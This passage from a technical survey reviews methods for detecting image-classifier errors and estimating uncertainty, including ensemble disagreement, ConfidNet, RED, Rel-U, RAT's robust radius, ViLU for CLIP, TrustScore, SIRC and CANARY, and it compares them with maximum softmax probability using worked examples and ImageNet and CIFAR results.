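Suppose half of all trained networks give "husky" a probability of 0.9 for some image, and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information between single networks is 0.368. If we average the networks in random pairs, some pairs give 0.9, some 0.5 and some 0.1, and the mutual information between pairs is 0.184. Between groups of four it is 0.087, and it approaches zero as the groups grow. It falls because averaging hides the disagreement within each group, although the individual networks still disagree as much as before.

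Kirsch confirmed this with 24 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, the groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data. Their disagreement also became a modestly worse way to distinguish those photographs from CIFAR-10 images.

He suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network, because its layers average the outputs of many units. A wide network would then act like an ensemble, and several wide networks like an ensemble of ensembles. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less at similar accuracy. But their uncertainty scores became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, because detection depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

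If large networks contain hidden ensembles, it should be possible to extract them. Many image classifiers average information from different parts of the image before making a prediction. Kirsch removed this step from four pretrained ImageNet networks, so that each part produced its own prediction, and tested them on ImageNet-V2. For the ResNets, disagreement between these predictions was in some respects a better guide to errors than the original network's entropy, but temperature scaling removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they do not prove his explanation.

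Later tests only partly support a general collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty fell as ViTs grew. For ResNets with 12 to 60 million parameters on CIFAR-10, it stayed roughly flat with Monte Carlo dropout and rose with another Bayesian method. Their image experiments used CIFAR and ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so the results may not apply to large classifiers of full-size images. They also measured average uncertainty, not how well it identifies errors.

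Less disagreement can be appropriate, since a model that has learned more should have less epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested this on image data with known true class probabilities. The gap between the predicted and true probabilities kept shrinking with more training data, even after the total loss had levelled off. Disagreement collapses in Kirsch's sense only if it falls faster than this gap.

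Two other papers reach different conclusions about whether that happens. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training can eliminate disagreement while real epistemic uncertainty remains. In other cases, disagreement mostly reflects the random starting weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement in language models falls only slowly as model size increases and captures a growing share of the remaining epistemic uncertainty. It is unclear which pattern holds for image classifiers with 95% or 99% accuracy on ImageNet.

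### Pretrained uncertainty modules

An alternative that takes less compute is to add a small network that estimates uncertainty from a large network's features. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, trained such modules for ViTs on the larger version of ImageNet. Each module learns to rank images by the classifier's loss on them. Because the classifier stays fixed, its accuracy does not change and its features can be computed in advance, which makes training up to 180 times faster. For a large ViT, this cut training from 18 days to under two and a half hours.

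The modules also worked on 11 of 12 datasets that they had not seen in training. Their AUROC was 0.791 on the original dataset and at most 0.758 on the new ones. These values measure how well the module predicts the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar one, so they are not comparable with the MSP results. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the modules mainly detect ambiguous images, not gaps in what the network has learned. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, an older version that trained the classifier and the module together was worse than plain softmax at predicting errors.

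## Training an error detector when training errors are few

An error detector can also be a second model trained on labelled examples to tell a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. It needs wrong predictions to learn from, but an accurate classifier makes few. The shortage is worst on the classifier's own training images, which a large network can fit almost perfectly. The table shows how many errors remain among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at three levels of training accuracy.

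| Training accuracy | Errors | Errors per class | Correct predictions per error | Loss of a constant detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 128,000 | 128 | 9 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 12,800 | 13 | 99 | 0.056 |
| 99.9% | 1,280 | 1.3 | 999 | 0.008 |

The last column is the cross-entropy of a detector that ignores the image and always outputs the classifier's average accuracy. Such a detector is useless, but at 99.9% accuracy its loss is already close to zero. Training can reduce the loss only a little further, and a large detector can do this by memorising the few errors.

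Training errors are also unrepresentative of the errors a classifier makes on new images. The classifier has adapted to its training images, so it is more confident on them than on new ones. The images it still gets wrong after long training probably include many with wrong labels. Images kept out of training avoid both problems, but there are fewer of them, and some of their errors must be saved to test the detector.

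### Predicting the probability of the true class

In 2019, Corbière and colleagues proposed ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class, instead of predicting only whether the classifier is right. When the classifier is right, this probability equals the maximum softmax probability (MSP). When it is wrong, the probability is lower than the MSP and can't exceed 0.5. For example, if a classifier gives "husky" 0.90 and "malamute" 0.08 for a picture of a malamute, the MSP is 0.90 but the probability of the true class is 0.08. The network has to estimate this probability because the true class of a new image is unknown.

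ConfidNet trains the error detector to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, so the detector can also learn from differences among correct predictions. A correct prediction with probability 0.45 gets a lower target than one with probability 0.99, whereas a yes-or-no target would treat them the same. This only partly makes up for the shortage of errors, because once the classifier fits its training set, the probability of the true class is close to 1 for nearly every training image and the target hardly varies.

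Independent comparisons mostly favour the MSP over ConfidNet. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) ranked eight scores by AUROC on 125 small datasets from the UCI collection, which is mostly tabular. The MSP had an average rank of 2.8 and ConfidNet 6.0, where 1 is best. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG16 network, ConfidNet's average precision for errors was 45.8%, compared with 47.1% for the MSP. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet was very slightly ahead. Networks like these usually have about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 75% on CIFAR-100. All the detectors in the CIFAR tests used only the logits, which may have put ConfidNet at a disadvantage.

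Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class, so predicting that probability is equivalent to predicting the classifier's loss. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested a loss predictor of this kind on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On CIFAR-10, the predictor's AUROC was 0.966, above the MSP's 0.899. On ImageNet, where this version of CLIP has about 62% accuracy, it was 0.787, below the MSP's 0.808.

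### Changing the loss

The cross-entropy loss limits how much a single error can influence a detector. Suppose a detector gives every prediction a 0.99 probability of being correct. The gradient with respect to the detector's logit has magnitude 0.99 for an error, which lowers the output, and 0.01 for a correct prediction, which raises it. At 99% accuracy there are 99 correct predictions per error, so the gradients cancel and the output stays at 0.99 unless the detector finds features that separate errors from correct predictions.

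*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021) studied this problem on ImageNet. Detectors trained with cross-entropy, focal loss or ConfidNet's loss all overfitted the training images, among which correct predictions far outnumbered wrong ones. The steep slope loss uses two crossing curves, shaped like playground slides facing in opposite directions. It is meant to push correct and wrong predictions to opposite sides of the detector's decision boundary. Its steep penalty for examples on the wrong side can let one error outweigh many correct predictions.

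The experiments also covered two altered versions of the ImageNet validation set, one with changed image styles and one with small changes designed to mislead the classifier (adversarial changes). Lafon and colleagues did not include the steep slope loss in their later comparison, so their study does not independently test it.

### Correcting the MSP instead of replacing it

Qiu and Miikkulainen's own method, RED, keeps the MSP as a starting point and learns only how to correct it.

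1. Give each training prediction a target of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Subtract the MSP from the target. With an MSP of 0.95, this residual is 0.05 for a correct prediction and −0.95 for a wrong one.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the residuals. This is a statistical model that estimates the residual of a new example from those of similar training examples. Similarity here depends on both the input and the full list of class probabilities.
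4. Add the estimated residual to the MSP of the new example.

With $r$ the training residuals, $K$ the matrix of similarities among training examples, $k_*$ the similarities between the new example and each training example, and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise level, the score is

$$s(x_*) = \text{MSP}(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} r.$$

If the new example resembles nothing in the training data, $k_*$ is close to zero and the score stays close to the MSP. This default helps when errors are scarce, because the detector doesn't have to learn the whole ranking from them. RED also learns from the validation images held out from the classifier's training, which add errors the classifier has not had a chance to fit.

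On the UCI datasets, RED had a significantly higher AUROC than the MSP on 61 datasets and a significantly lower one on only 1, with no clear difference on 60. Its gain in average precision was largest for classifiers with high accuracy or few errors. Some datasets had fewer than one error per run on average, so chance must strongly affect their results. On CIFAR-10, RED raised average precision from 47.1% to 49.9% for the VGG16 network and from 48.8% to 52.5% for a wide ResNet. A Gaussian process without RED's design reached an average precision of only 6.4% on the wide ResNet.

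Qiu and Miikkulainen did not test RED on ImageNet. They note that it cannot be used if the classifier makes no errors on its training or validation images, and suggest reserving some data that include at least one image it misclassifies.

### Learning from held-out errors

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, fit their detector, Rel-U, to held-out predictions only. It measures uncertainty as

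$$U(x) = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,\pi_i\,\pi_j,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is a learned weight for each pair of classes. A pair gets a high weight if the two classes tend to share the probability in wrong predictions more than in correct ones. If a classifier is often wrong when it hesitates between "husky" and "malamute", for example, the same hesitation on a new image counts heavily.

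Dadalto and colleagues report that a few hundred to a few thousand labelled images are enough to train an error detector. In 11 of 20 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Rel-U missed the smallest share of errors at a fixed threshold, although AUROC differed little between methods.

ImageNet is much harder for this approach because its thousand classes form 499,500 pairs. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) fitted Rel-U to about 5,000 held-out images for a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy, which provided about 1,200 errors for training. Rel-U's AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.864 for the MSP. Lafon and colleagues also found Rel-U worse than the MSP on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.751 for CLIP. A plausible reason is that there were too few errors for so many pairs. A classifier with 99% accuracy would make only about 50 errors on the same 5,000 images.

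### Making hard examples or giving them more weight

OpenMix, which Zhu and colleagues also published in 2023, makes artificial hard examples instead of relying on the classifier's mistakes. According to Yan and Weng, it creates uncertain examples using images from outside the training set, and the network learns to reject them. This requires many extra images. Their comparison used 300,000 for CIFAR-10, six times the size of its training set, and 1.8 million photographs of places for ImageNet.

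On CIFAR-10, OpenMix raised the AUROC of a WideResNet from 0.898 to 0.955, while accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.1%. It did not help a 110-layer ResNet, whose AUROC went from 0.924 to 0.921 and whose accuracy fell from 96.4% to 95.4%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, use the existing training images but adjust how confident the classifier should be on each. They measure difficulty with the features $g$ that CLIP computes for an image. An image is easy if its features are typical of its labelled class $y$ and unusual for the dataset as a whole:

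$$\text{difficulty} = (g - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (g - \mu_y) \;-\; (g - \mu)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (g - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average of the class and $\mu$ that of all images. $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe how features vary within classes and overall. (The published formulas have the opposite signs, which contradicts the accompanying text.) Cui and colleagues convert the difficulty to a weight $s$ between 0 and 1 and train with

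$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_y - \alpha\, s\, H(\pi).$$

The second term, where $H$ is the entropy, encourages lower confidence on difficult images, whereas label smoothing encourages the same reduction in confidence on every image.

To check the difficulty measure, Cui and colleagues used it to sort the ImageNet validation images. An ordinary ResNet-34 misclassified almost 90% of the 500 hardest. But the measure uses each image's label, so mislabelled images also count as hard, and some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. Difficulty can guide training, but it can't serve as a confidence score for new images, which have no labels.

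### Distance to the decision boundary

Yan and Weng use a different confidence score, the robust radius. It is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier change its answer:

$$\text{RR}(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x + \delta) \ne \hat{y}(x)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A small radius means the image lies close to the boundary between two classes, so the prediction is less trustworthy.

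Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a large network, so Yan and Weng search in a single direction. They calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the predicted class less likely, then change all pixels by the same amount in the harmful direction. They measure the distance in two ways:

- **RR-BS** doubles the change until the prediction flips, then narrows down the exact point by repeatedly halving the interval. This takes 25 runs of the network per image, in addition to the calculation of the direction.
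- **RR-Fast** runs the network on the image and on one slightly changed copy. It assumes that the logits continue to change at the same rate and works out where another class would overtake the predicted one.

With $z_1$ the logit of the predicted class and $z_i'$ the rate at which logit $i$ changes, class $i$ catches up at

$$t_i = \frac{z_1 - z_i}{z_i' - z_1'}.$$

The radius is the smallest positive $t_i$. (The published formula has the sign of the denominator reversed.)

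Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and adding 0.01 to every pixel changes them to 1, 4 and 8. The logits then change at rates of −400, 100 and 700 per unit of pixel change. At these rates, the second class's logit would equal the first's after a change of 2/500 = 0.0040, and the third's would do so after 4/1,100 = 0.0036, so the radius is 0.0036. The third class is easier to reach than the second, although the margin between the two largest logits is measured against the second.

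RR-Fast processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second and RR-BS only 60, with nearly the same AUROC (0.957 and 0.959).

### Training with the radius in mind

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to raise its loss, which increases the distance between images and the decision boundary. Yan and Weng tried this, then tried altering images to lower the loss instead. The table shows the median radius for a ResNet-18, in units of 0.0001.

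| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.4 | 4.9 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.825 |

Both methods moved correct and wrong predictions in the same direction, so neither improved the ranking. Radius Aware Training (RAT) therefore combines them. With $\ell$ the cross-entropy, it adds this term to the ordinary loss:

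$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAT}} = \begin{cases} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\, \ell(x+\delta) & \text{if the prediction is right} \\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\, \ell(x+\delta) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the network classifies a training image correctly, training applies a harmful change of up to $\varepsilon = 0.001$ to the image, which moves the boundary further away. If the network misclassifies the image, training applies a helpful change instead. A misclassified image that is close to being classified correctly then adds little to the loss, so training does less to push it further from the boundary.

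RAT needs no extra images, but it still depends on training errors. At 99.9% training accuracy, the second case would apply only to the one image in a thousand that is misclassified, so RAT would be almost the same as adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, the robust radius detected the errors of a RAT-trained WideResNet with an AUROC of 0.959, while the MSP reached 0.898 on an ordinarily trained network. Both networks had 97.6% accuracy. The test images included only about 190 errors, but the gain is more than three times its standard error by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

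It is less clear that treating correct and wrong predictions separately caused the gain. When Yan and Weng used the radius as the score for every training method, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.926, adversarial training 0.955 and RAT 0.959. The difference between RAT and adversarial training is smaller than the standard deviation of the adversarial result. The RAT runs also used mixup, which by itself gave the WideResNet an AUROC of 0.934.

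On ImageNet, the gains over the MSP nearly disappear. The table includes OpenMix and difficulty weighting for comparison. Yan and Weng measured all the ResNet-50 results, and Cui and colleagues measured the ResNet-34 results.

| Classifier and training | Score | Top-1 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | MSP | 76.2% | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, OpenMix | MSP | 77.0% | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50, RAT | MSP | 77.3% | 0.868 |
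| ResNet-50, RAT | Robust radius | 77.3% | 0.847 |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | MSP | 73.6% | 0.860 |
| ResNet-34, difficulty weighting | MSP | 74.1% | 0.865 |

No training method adds more than 0.005 to the AUROC, and the robust radius does worse than the MSP. Difficulty weighting has a clearer effect on calibration, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.053 to 0.016. For some networks, Cattelan and Silva's logit repair raises AUROC much more than any of the training methods.

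### Ranking among high-confidence predictions

Yan and Weng also evaluated the methods on only the predictions above a confidence threshold. As they raised this threshold, the AUROC of every method fell. The robust radius's AUROC fell the least, which they take as evidence that overconfidence affects it less than the other methods.

Part of this fall comes from the selection, because raising the threshold removes the low-confidence errors, which are easy to find. In the opening example, the AUROC for all ten predictions is 0.625. Seven of them have a confidence of at least 0.90. One of these seven is wrong, and only two of the six correct ones have higher confidence, so the AUROC falls to 0.333 although the classifier is the same.

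The selection also puts the MSP at a particular disadvantage, because it leaves little variation in the MSP while other scores can still vary widely. For someone who accepts only confident predictions and wants a second check on them, the robust radius may be more useful than its overall AUROC suggests. The result does not show that errors become harder to rank as a classifier becomes more accurate.

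### Vision-language classifiers, which supply many errors

CLIP can classify images without training on the dataset's labels, an approach called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a husky". CLIP turns the image and every text into vectors and applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and each text. The largest resulting probability is the classifier's MSP.

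Since CLIP has not fitted the ImageNet labels, the whole ImageNet training set can serve as fresh data for an error detector. At about 62% accuracy, it contains nearly half a million errors. Lafon and colleagues' method, ViLU, makes use of them while leaving CLIP unchanged. Its detector receives three vectors:

- the image vector,
- the text vector of the predicted class,
- a weighted mixture of the text vectors of all classes, in which a learned attention mechanism gives more weight to classes relevant to the image.

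A small four-layer network then estimates the probability that the prediction is wrong. Because the mixture indicates which alternatives were available, the network can learn that "Siberian husky" is a risky answer when "American Eskimo dog" is one of them.

ViLU trains on a yes-or-no target and gives each error a weight of

$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{wrong predictions}}\right),$$

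which equals the negative logarithm of the error rate. At CLIP's error rate on ImageNet, $w$ is about 0.97, so it barely changes the loss. At an error rate of 1% it would be 4.6, but with 99 correct predictions per error, the errors would still carry only about 4% of the total weight. The formula would therefore not balance the two groups for a very accurate classifier.

On ImageNet, ViLU reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.808 for the MSP and 0.815 for BayesVLM, which applies a Laplace approximation to CLIP. Most of ViLU's gain came from giving the detector CLIP's predicted class as an input, which raised AUROC from 0.787 with the image alone to 0.888. The mixture of alternatives added the rest. The yes-or-no target also worked better than predicting the loss (0.886 compared with 0.848, both without weighting), perhaps because a graded target helps less when errors are plentiful.

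ViLU needed only 2.5% of the ImageNet training images to beat the MSP. That is about 32,000 images, of which about 12,000 were misclassified, nearly as many errors as a classifier with 99% training accuracy makes on the entire training set.

The comparison with the MSP somewhat overstates ViLU's advantage, because ViLU learns from ImageNet labels and the zero-shot classifier does not. A user with that many labels could also train a better classifier. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and applied it to 12 other datasets, most of the advantage disappeared. Its average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the MSP. Much of the gain on ImageNet therefore seems to come from learning which errors CLIP makes on that dataset.

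With only a few labels per class, the gains are small. In *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapt CLIP by learning part of the text for each class from up to 16 images. They also make artificial hard examples by cropping each image at random and keeping the crop that least resembles its class. On ImageNet, their method reached an AUROC of 0.831 at 72.0% accuracy, compared with 0.828 at 71.4% for CoOp, a similar method without the crops.

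Zeng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.697 for the MSP of unadapted CLIP, while Lafon and colleagues report 0.810 for the same version. The softmax temperature may explain the difference, since Zeng and colleagues set it to 1 by default and CLIP's own is about 0.01. Changing the temperature this much can change how MSP ranks the images.

### Higher accuracy and better ranking

Lafon and colleagues found that the MSP and BayesVLM rank errors well only where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is high. The table shows the MSP results for nine of their datasets. In the last three, CLIP had to match each image with its caption from a batch of 1,024.

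| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 18.1% | 0.757 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 35.8% | 0.641 |
| Textures | 43.0% | 0.774 |
| Car models | 60.1% | 0.814 |
| Human actions | 61.6% | 0.841 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.1% | 0.788 |
| CC3M captions | 58.8% | 0.839 |
| CC12M captions | 73.5% | 0.888 |
| LAION-400M captions | 90.5% | 0.917 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC in this table is 0.87. The correlation should be negative if higher accuracy generally made errors harder to detect. However, the datasets differ in many other ways, and accuracy on LAION-400M is high partly because its makers used CLIP to select its images and captions.

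Two further comparisons each use a single dataset, which avoids the problem of comparing different ones. On CC12M, Lafon and colleagues made the task harder by adding captions to choose from, while keeping the model and images the same. The MSP's AUROC fell from 0.927 with 128 captions to 0.837 with 32,768. On ImageNet, larger models, which are usually more accurate, ranked their own errors better. AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.829 between two sizes of CLIP, and from 0.842 to 0.868 between two sizes of SigLIP, a similar model.

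This and the near-zero correlation that Galil and colleagues found across 523 ImageNet classifiers are evidence against a simple rule that accuracy harms error detection. Higher accuracy can improve the MSP's ranking but leave a trained detector fewer errors to learn from. ViLU still improved on the MSP for the LAION captions, with an AUROC of 0.973, but errors were common there because accuracy was only 90.5%. It is unknown how well ViLU would learn from a classifier with 99% accuracy.

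## Adding information from the network's features

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from the features, and confidence scores such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) use only the logits. Several methods also use the features to find errors that the MSP misses, but most of them rank errors worse than the MSP does. CANARY (Shin and Kim, 2026) ranks them slightly better on corrupted and unusual images, for ImageNet classifiers with 80% to 86% top-1 accuracy. *ShiftGuard*, however, tested a simpler method on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and found that adding a feature distance made error detection clearly worse.

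### What the MSP ignores

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 features. For any image, there is one direction in which a small change to these features raises the MSP fastest. A small change at right angles to that direction leaves the MSP almost the same. With $W$ the weights of the last layer, the direction is

$$\nabla_h\,\text{MSP} = W^\top\,\nabla_z\,\text{MSP},$$

a single vector in a space of 768 dimensions. The MSP is therefore insensitive to small changes in the other 767, which is the structural blind spot that Shin and Kim describe.

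The same count applies to any score that is a single number, including CANARY's own, so it isn't a weakness particular to the MSP. The direction also differs from image to image. The argument shows only that a useful addition to the MSP has to respond to changes that don't affect the MSP. Shin and Kim acknowledge that whether any of these changes are related to errors has to be tested empirically.

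Some networks lose information even before the softmax. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in feature space have no effect on the logits, and scores computed from the logits cannot use them. ViT-B/16 has fewer features than classes, so its logits can preserve everything in the features. But the amount of information the logits ignore does not reliably predict how much a detector can gain from it. CANARY helps the ResNet-50 much less than it helps Swin-B, a transformer with 1,024 features.

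### TrustScore and SIRC

TrustScore is an early way to use the features. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare a new image with labelled training images in two steps. They first discard a share of each class's training images, the ones furthest from their neighbours, because these may be outliers. They then calculate

$$\text{trust}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

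Suppose a classifier predicts "husky". If the nearest husky is at a distance of 2 and the nearest image of any other class is at a distance of 4, the score is 4/2 = 2. If the distances are swapped, the score is 2/4 = 0.5, a sign that the image looks more like another class.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high TrustScore means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The answer can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes errors on ambiguous images. In their experiments, TrustScore beat the classifier's own confidence on low- and moderate-dimensional data, but high-dimensional features were harder. Consistent with this, Shin and Kim found that TrustScore matched or exceeded the MSP's AUROC in only 17 of 385 comparisons on ImageNet networks.

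SIRC keeps the MSP and adds a second score to it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed it for classifiers that also receive images from unknown classes. The second score $s_2$ is either the overall size of the features or a measure of how little of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation. It tends to be low for unfamiliar images. With $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ its mean and standard deviation on familiar ones,

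$$\text{SIRC}(x) = -(1-\text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-(s_2-\mu_2+3\sigma_2)/\sigma_2}\right).$$

For an MSP of 0.90, the result is −0.105 if $s_2$ is average, −0.20 if it is three standard deviations below average, and −0.84 if it is five below. The second score therefore has little effect when an image looks familiar but dominates when it looks very strange. Xia and Bouganis wanted to detect unknown classes without losing the MSP's ability to identify errors on familiar ones. They did not expect the second score to identify those errors.

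They also explain why detectors of unfamiliar images often fail at finding errors. A benchmark for unfamiliar images counts a husky photo as familiar even when the classifier mislabels it, so a detector can do better on the benchmark by scoring wrong predictions more like correct ones, which makes errors harder to find.

### Why distances to classes add little

A classifier's last layer already compares the features with every class. Suppose a detector measures how much closer an image is to the average $\mu_k$ of class $k$ than to the average $\mu_j$ of class $j$. The squares of the features cancel:

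$$\|h-\mu_j\|^2 - \|h-\mu_k\|^2 = 2(\mu_k-\mu_j)\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

The gap between two logits has the same form, $(w_k-w_j)\cdot h$ plus a constant. The two quantities are not identical, because the weights $w_k$ are learned and need not match the class averages. But both mostly measure how well the features separate the two classes, and training has already tuned the logits for that.

Shin and Kim tested how much useful information a feature distance adds to the MSP. They varied how they measured distance, which directions they included, and whether they compared an image with all training images or only with those of its predicted class. When they used the distance alone on ViT-B/16, comparing only with the predicted class raised AUROC by 0.056, the largest effect of the three choices. When they combined the distance with the MSP, that gain fell to about 0.002 on every network.

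The remainder still matters on difficult images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong, the comparison with the predicted class improved on the MSP for every network. For ViT-B/16, the comparison with all training images made the combined score worse than the MSP alone.

### CANARY step by step

CANARY measures how unusual an image is for its predicted class, then combines this with the MSP. It requires no further training of the network.

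1. **Find the main directions of variation.** Take the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which they vary most.
2. **Remove them.** Subtract the average feature vector $\mu$, then remove the part that lies along the top 512 directions, the columns of $V$. The rest is the residual $r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(h-\mu)$. For ViT-B/16, it has 256 dimensions.
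3. **Measure the distance.** Among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class, find the one whose residual is 100th nearest to the new image's. The distance to it is $d(x)$. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so a single stray neighbour has little influence.
4. **Convert to percentiles.** Let $s_r$ be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and $s_m$ the share with a lower MSP. Both are low for suspicious predictions and can be compared directly.
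5. **Combine the logarithms** with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

To choose $w$, Shin and Kim split the ordinary validation images in half, find the weight with the highest AUROC on one half and check it on the other. They average the result over five random splits and use the same weight for all shifted images. The logarithm gives extreme values more influence. It falls by 0.22 from the 50th percentile to the 40th, and by 0.69 from the 2nd to the 1st.

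This example uses invented numbers and only four features. A network labels image A "husky" with an MSP of 0.93. The image's features, minus the average, are 3.0, −1.2, 0.9 and 1.2 along the four directions found in step 1. Removing the top two directions leaves the residual (0.9, 1.2). The 100th nearest husky has the residual (0.3, 0.4), so the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2} = 1.0$. Only 3% of correctly classified validation images have a larger distance, while 60% have a lower MSP. Image B has a lower MSP than image A, but its features are typical of its class.

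| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| MSP percentile $s_m$ | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Distance percentile $s_r$ | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Combined score, w = 0.95 | −0.66 | −1.03 |
| Combined score, w = 0.70 | −1.41 | −0.94 |

The MSP and CANARY with a weight of 0.95 both rank A above B. With a weight of 0.70, CANARY ranks A below B because A's features are unusual. Shin and Kim's weights ranged from 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-50 to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4.

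Step 2 matters less than the reasoning behind it suggests. When Shin and Kim varied the share of removed directions from 0 to 90%, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, where CANARY adds 0.008, removing between 0 and 512 directions changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.001. They explain that the combination with the MSP makes the class information in those directions redundant anyway. The removal does save storage. For ViT-B/16, the reference features take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image takes about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card.

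### Results on shifted images

Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 sets of shifted images. Seventy-five of the sets come from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They compared CANARY with 19 scores, including the MSP.

CANARY's excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC) was at least as good as the MSP's in 382 of the 385 comparisons. Both scores rank the same predictions in each comparison, so differences in accuracy cannot distort this result. CANARY also had the best E-AURC of the 20 scores in 308 comparisons. Its AUROC was at least as good as the MSP's in 379 comparisons and at most 0.0002 lower in the rest.

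| Network | Top-1 accuracy, ordinary images | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | Weight w | AUROC of MSP, shifted | AUROC of CANARY, shifted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
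| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

The improvement is very reliable but small. If the scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier calculations, a detector that catches 80% of EfficientNet-B4's errors would flag 30% of its correct predictions with the MSP and 28% with CANARY. For ViT-B/16, the share would be about 26% with either.

The count of 382 out of 385 also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because 375 of the comparisons come from ImageNet-C, whose 75 sets are altered copies of the same photographs. With a weight of 0.95, CANARY's score is so close to the MSP that it could hardly be much worse.

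The gains are larger on natural changes than on artificial corruptions, as the AUROC values for two of the networks show. ObjectNet, in the last row, is a set of independently collected photographs that Shin and Kim held back as a further test.

| Test images | EfficientNet-B4, MSP | EfficientNet-B4, CANARY | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
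| Blur | 0.826 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Weather | 0.839 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Digital corruptions | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.827 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.624 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| ObjectNet | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

Corruption lowers the MSP's AUROC by only a few hundredths, which roughly fits the finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that rankings on ImageNet hold up well as images get worse. On ImageNet-A, which is much harder, the ResNet-50's MSP has an AUROC of only 0.554 and CANARY has 0.556, so neither is much better than guessing. These scores are low partly because ImageNet-A's creators selected its images using networks of the same design.

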